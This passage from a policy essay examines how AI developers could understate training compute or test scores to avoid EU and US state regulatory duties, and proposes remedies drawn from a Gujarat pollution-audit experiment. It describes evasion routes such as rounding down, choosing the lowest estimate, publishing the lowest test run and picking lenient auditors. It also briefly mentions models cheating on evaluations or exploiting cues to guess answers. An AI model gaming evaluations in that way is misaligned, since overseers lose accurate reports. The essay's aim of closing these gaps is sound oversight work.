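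### What European law requires

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed 10^25 FLOP or will cross it. The Commission reasons that a provider can estimate the total before the main training run because it has already allocated its chips. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring its compute use, even after release. In either case, the Commission expects the provider to document how it made the estimate, but this expectation appears only in the non-binding guidelines.

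Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Failing to notify the Commission when required doesn't delay the systemic-risk duties, which apply from the moment the provider's model met the threshold.

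A provider that records 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP sends no notification, but it must still give technical documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The guidelines use the narrower definition of training compute for models without systemic risk, so the figure in that documentation may omit the compute used to generate synthetic data, which would have put the model over the threshold. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty under certain conditions, unless their models have systemic risk. The provider of an open-source model recorded just below the threshold can therefore avoid both the notification and the documentation.

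The Commission can still request information about such a model, a company that builds on the model can complain, and the Commission's scientific panel can issue an alert. But in each case, somebody first has to suspect that particular model. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into compliance, and this deadline applies to most of the models on Epoch AI's list of large training runs.

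### What the states require

All three states prohibit false or misleading statements by developers. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier version of the act the governor signed, covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own safety frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A compute total isn't obviously a statement about catastrophic risk, and the bill's reporting rules don't require developers to disclose one. A developer that published a total calculated by a defensible method could also claim the exemption.

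Recording too little compute doesn't change a model's legal status, because the definition depends on the compute the developer actually used. A developer that trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but recorded 9.9 × 10^25 breaks the law if it releases the model without a transparency report. This violation is hard to detect. The record-keeping duties in the Illinois bill cover audit reports and information that developers redact from published documents, but not the logs behind a compute total. The bill protects "covered employees" from retaliation, but the term includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who adds up chip-hours may not qualify.

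The independent audits that Illinois requires from 2028 don't close this gap either. The bill's text and a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026) both limit the audit to the section on safety frameworks, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering compliance with the act's obligations in general. An auditor working under the safety framework section could discover that a developer had ignored its own capability thresholds. But the definition of a frontier model is in a different section, and a company that puts its model's training compute below 10^26 operations wouldn't hire an auditor at all.

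In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the act. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's penalties have the same structure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

No authority appears to have publicly penalised a developer over a compute figure or a test score. The New York and Illinois laws take effect only in January 2027, so in 2026 only California and the Commission could have acted. The Commission has had the power to fine for only a few months and describes its approach as "collaborative, staged, and proportionate". The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that the figures are accurate.

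### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports the results to the state regulator. From the start, auditors needed certification, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

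These safeguards didn't work. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. The researchers infer that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010, randomly assigning 233 of 473 factories to it and leaving the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings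 matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at factories under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| Result | Old system | New system |
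|---|---|---|
| Auditors' smoke-particle readings at 75 to 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for smoke particles, while independent repeat checks found that 59 percent did. The checks also ruled out the possibility that the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit because factories had adjusted their equipment to stay just within the law, as carmakers do with fuel economy. If they had, the independent readings would have clustered there too.

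Some audit firms worked under both systems. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they audited a factory under the new system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

Accurate reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator closed or threatened to close factories in less than 10 percent of cases when pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was over ten times the limit.

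The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomise that change. They tentatively put the costs of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if auditors and the people checking them began to collude.

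### How far this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in all markets for outside audits. In every such market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. Illinois will have the same arrangement. Its audits will also involve thresholds, since a developer's framework must describe how it assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rules on certification and rotation can fail when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

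The Gujarat study is weaker evidence that the same remedy would work for AI. In Gujarat, an engineering college could take a second smoke sample ten days later using the same standard method. An evaluator can repeat a test in much the same way to check a score, but cannot repeat a training run to check its reported compute.

Random checks would also be less likely to catch a false report from a developer with only one model near the threshold. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and hundreds of factories. If the colleges selected each reading independently, an auditor that falsified ten readings had about an 89 percent chance that a college would repeat at least one of them. A developer with a single model near the threshold reports only one figure, and a check of a random fifth of such figures would miss it 80 percent of the time. A regulator would do better to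 check every figure close to the threshold.

AI auditors would also need time to learn how each developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor has to invest in understanding a client. They add that auditors in a market with few firms may have more to lose from a bad reputation, but that recent American history shows this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

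In each year of the experiment, between a quarter and just over a third of the factories in each group filed no audit, in some cases because they claimed that the rules didn't cover them. The new system didn't significantly change this. A developer just under the threshold poses a similar problem, because better auditors can't correct the figures of a company that never commissions an audit. AI regulators therefore also need rules that apply below the threshold.

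### Rules for compute figures

The easiest improvement would be to require developers to compare their unrounded total with the threshold, which would remove the shift that rounding can cause. If developers must report a rounded figure, they should round up. Any total above 10^25 FLOP would then appear as at least 1.1 × 10^25, and no total at or below 10^25 would appear to exceed it.

Rounding up works less well for thresholds that aren't round numbers. A company that modifies a model with systemic risk and doesn't know the original compute faces a threshold of about 3.33 × 10^24. If it used 3.31 × 10^24, rounding up to two figures would give 3.4 × 10^24 and wrongly put it above the threshold. Comparing unrounded figures avoids this, as long as developers also leave their inputs unrounded.

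Neither rule helps if the regulator never sees the figure. A notification band would require providers to report totals somewhat below the threshold, but would not impose the duties that apply above it. For the European threshold, the band could start at about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the lowest estimate the Commission's error margin allows for a model at 10^25. A provider whose model had crossed the threshold could then estimate a total below the band only by breaking the accuracy rule.

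Such a band would probably affect few companies. If models are as common just below 10^25 as just above it, the forecasts for 2028 imply about 11 to 31 models in the band. Their providers would have to submit a calculation they should already have. The reports would give analysts the figures they need to test for bunching. Some developers might try to stay below the band, but they would have less reason to, because entering it would mean only paperwork. The main obstacle is that the AI Act requires notification only from providers whose models meet the threshold, so a binding band would probably need an amendment. Until then, the Commission could ask likely providers for their figures.

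To stop developers from choosing the lowest of several estimates, regulators could require them to make two estimates and to commit, before training, to a method for making and combining them. In the earlier example of a model 10 percent over the threshold, recording the average instead of the lower estimate more than halves the chance that the recorded figure is at or below the threshold. The rule must also specify the type of average.

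The two estimates must also be independent, so the provider can't calculate utilisation from the model's parameters and tokens. Keeping separate logs takes engineering time, and providers will sometimes change their training plans or find mistakes. They should be able to correct an estimate, as long as they keep the old one and apply the same checks to results above and below the threshold.

An itemised report would address the larger differences that come from deciding what to count. The provider would give separate totals for pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, recalculated results and any teacher model, and state which of them it included. An official could then recalculate the total under any set of counting rules and compare it fairly with other models' totals.

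To stop a provider from relabelling discarded text as a failed experiment, regulators could require it to label each computing job when the job starts and record any later change. The label might still be wrong, but the provider would have to choose it before knowing whether the model's status would depend on it.

The main drawback of itemised reports is the risk to confidentiality, since the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning would interest competitors. Providers could send the full version to the regulator and publish only the total and the categories it includes. The AI Act already requires the European Commission to protect trade secrets in the information it obtains through supervision. A standard form would also partly address Cohere's complaint that developers don't know how to calculate the total. Small items could remain rough estimates, as the Frontier Model Forum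 wants, if the provider lists them and the regulator limits their combined size.

### Rules for test scores

Developers have even more freedom in scoring tests, and the scores from the 50 hacking tasks ranged from 35 to 60 percent depending on what the developer counted. A registered plan would require the developer to make those choices before it sees any results. For example, the plan could specify that the developer will test a version of the model without safeguards on all 50 tasks, with five attempts at each, a token budget, and reruns after crashes. It might also require stronger safeguards unless the whole 95 percent interval for the score is below 50 percent.

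Developers can't publish every detail of a test in advance, because future models might learn the answers in training. They could instead give their test plan to a government testing institute, or publish a hash of it before the tests and release the text later. Anyone could then check the text against the hash to confirm that the developer hadn't changed the plan.

Registration has two weaknesses. A developer could run the tests informally, see the score and then register a plan that produces a convenient result. Developers would therefore have to register the plan before any test of that version of the model and disclose tests of earlier versions. A developer could also register a weak test from the start, such as one that allows only one attempt and uses generic software. Registration stops developers from changing the method after seeing the score, but somebody still has to judge whether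 the method was good enough.

Developers can reasonably object that they can't plan for every problem. OpenAI found that the name of a setting had helped its model guess answers in a biology test, and no one would have planned for that. A sensible rule would let developers depart from the plan if they explain why and publish the result under both methods. OpenAI did something similar when it published Astra's scores on the tests it was retiring. Developers should also state in the plan what they will do if a test becomes too easy, so that they can't drop it once a model passes.

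Full reporting would prevent a developer from running a test five times and publishing only the lowest score. The developer would have to list every run, including those it stopped or excluded, and say how it treated refusals and cheating. In the earlier example, the lowest score was 7 points too low on average, while the average of all five runs would usually be within about 5 points of the true value. Reporting a margin of error with the lowest score would not remove the bias, because the interval would still be centred on the wrong number.

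STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks them to explain what they tested, how they ran the tests and how the results influenced their decisions. Experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, 23 in all, advised on the standard, which comes with a three-page template. Some details of biology tests could help an attacker, so parts of a full report may have to stay confidential.

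STREAM and NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks are voluntary, but state law could give such standards some force. The Illinois General Assembly's bill requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices into their frameworks, and an auditor would check compliance with that section. The bill also requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, to make developers' claims easier to verify. But a developer could satisfy the standards requirement by describing a very limited use of a standard, so a direct duty to report all runs would be stronger.

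The European Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators may use inconsistent methods at first, and says the AI Office may work towards a common approach. The Commission should be cautious about fixing token budgets or test software in law, because newer models make better use of larger budgets. A rule requiring developers to report these settings would stay useful for longer than one prescribing them.

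### Who should choose the auditor?

The Illinois General Assembly's bill bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits payments that depend on the result. The auditor must also disclose conflicts of interest and describe its methods. These rules prevent a developer from paying openly for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient.

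As in Gujarat, the state would choose the auditor and pay it from a common fund. According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois's emergency management agency can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act. Legislators could extend those fees to pay for audits. An assignment of perhaps three years would give the auditor time to learn the company's systems, and a second team could repeat some of its work without notice.

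Developers would have legitimate concerns about an auditor they hadn't chosen, because the auditor would see unreleased models and security arrangements, and few firms may have the necessary expertise. The bill lets developers restrict note-taking and require auditors to work on their premises, which protects secrets but makes it harder for a second team to check the first team's work. If only two or three firms qualified, the state could let a developer reject one for a stated conflict of interest but not choose the replacement.

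A less intrusive option is to let the developer keep its own auditor and have a public body recheck a sample of the auditor's work. Duflo and colleagues, who studied auditors in Gujarat, thought that rechecks alone would give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency would still win them clients. The incentive would be stronger if the state published the results or barred inaccurate auditors.

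### How large a penalty?

If a company weighs only money, a fine deters it when the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would save $2 million by recording a training compute total just below the threshold, and that the state would discover one such case in ten. The fine would then have to exceed $20 million. An Illinois fine of $1 million for a first violation would be too small even if discovery were certain. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of €30 million, which would be large enough at the same odds. The state penalties are small for companies with revenue above $500 million, though such companies may fear bad publicity more than a fine.

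Raising fines is less effective when a misstatement is small and hard to prove. A court may hesitate to impose a huge fine on a developer that chose the lower of two defensible estimates. Regulators also tend to focus on serious violations, as Gujarat's did, so a developer 10 percent over a threshold may reasonably expect a warning.

A penalty for missing records would be easier to apply, because the state would only have to show that the developer had failed to keep its estimates, job labels or list of test runs, not that it had meant to mislead anyone. The duty to keep records would have to start well below the threshold, perhaps at half of it, so that a developer couldn't escape it by recording a slightly lower total. If a developer promptly reports an honest mistake, the penalty should be small or waived, so that it has a reason to keep checking its figures after filing them.
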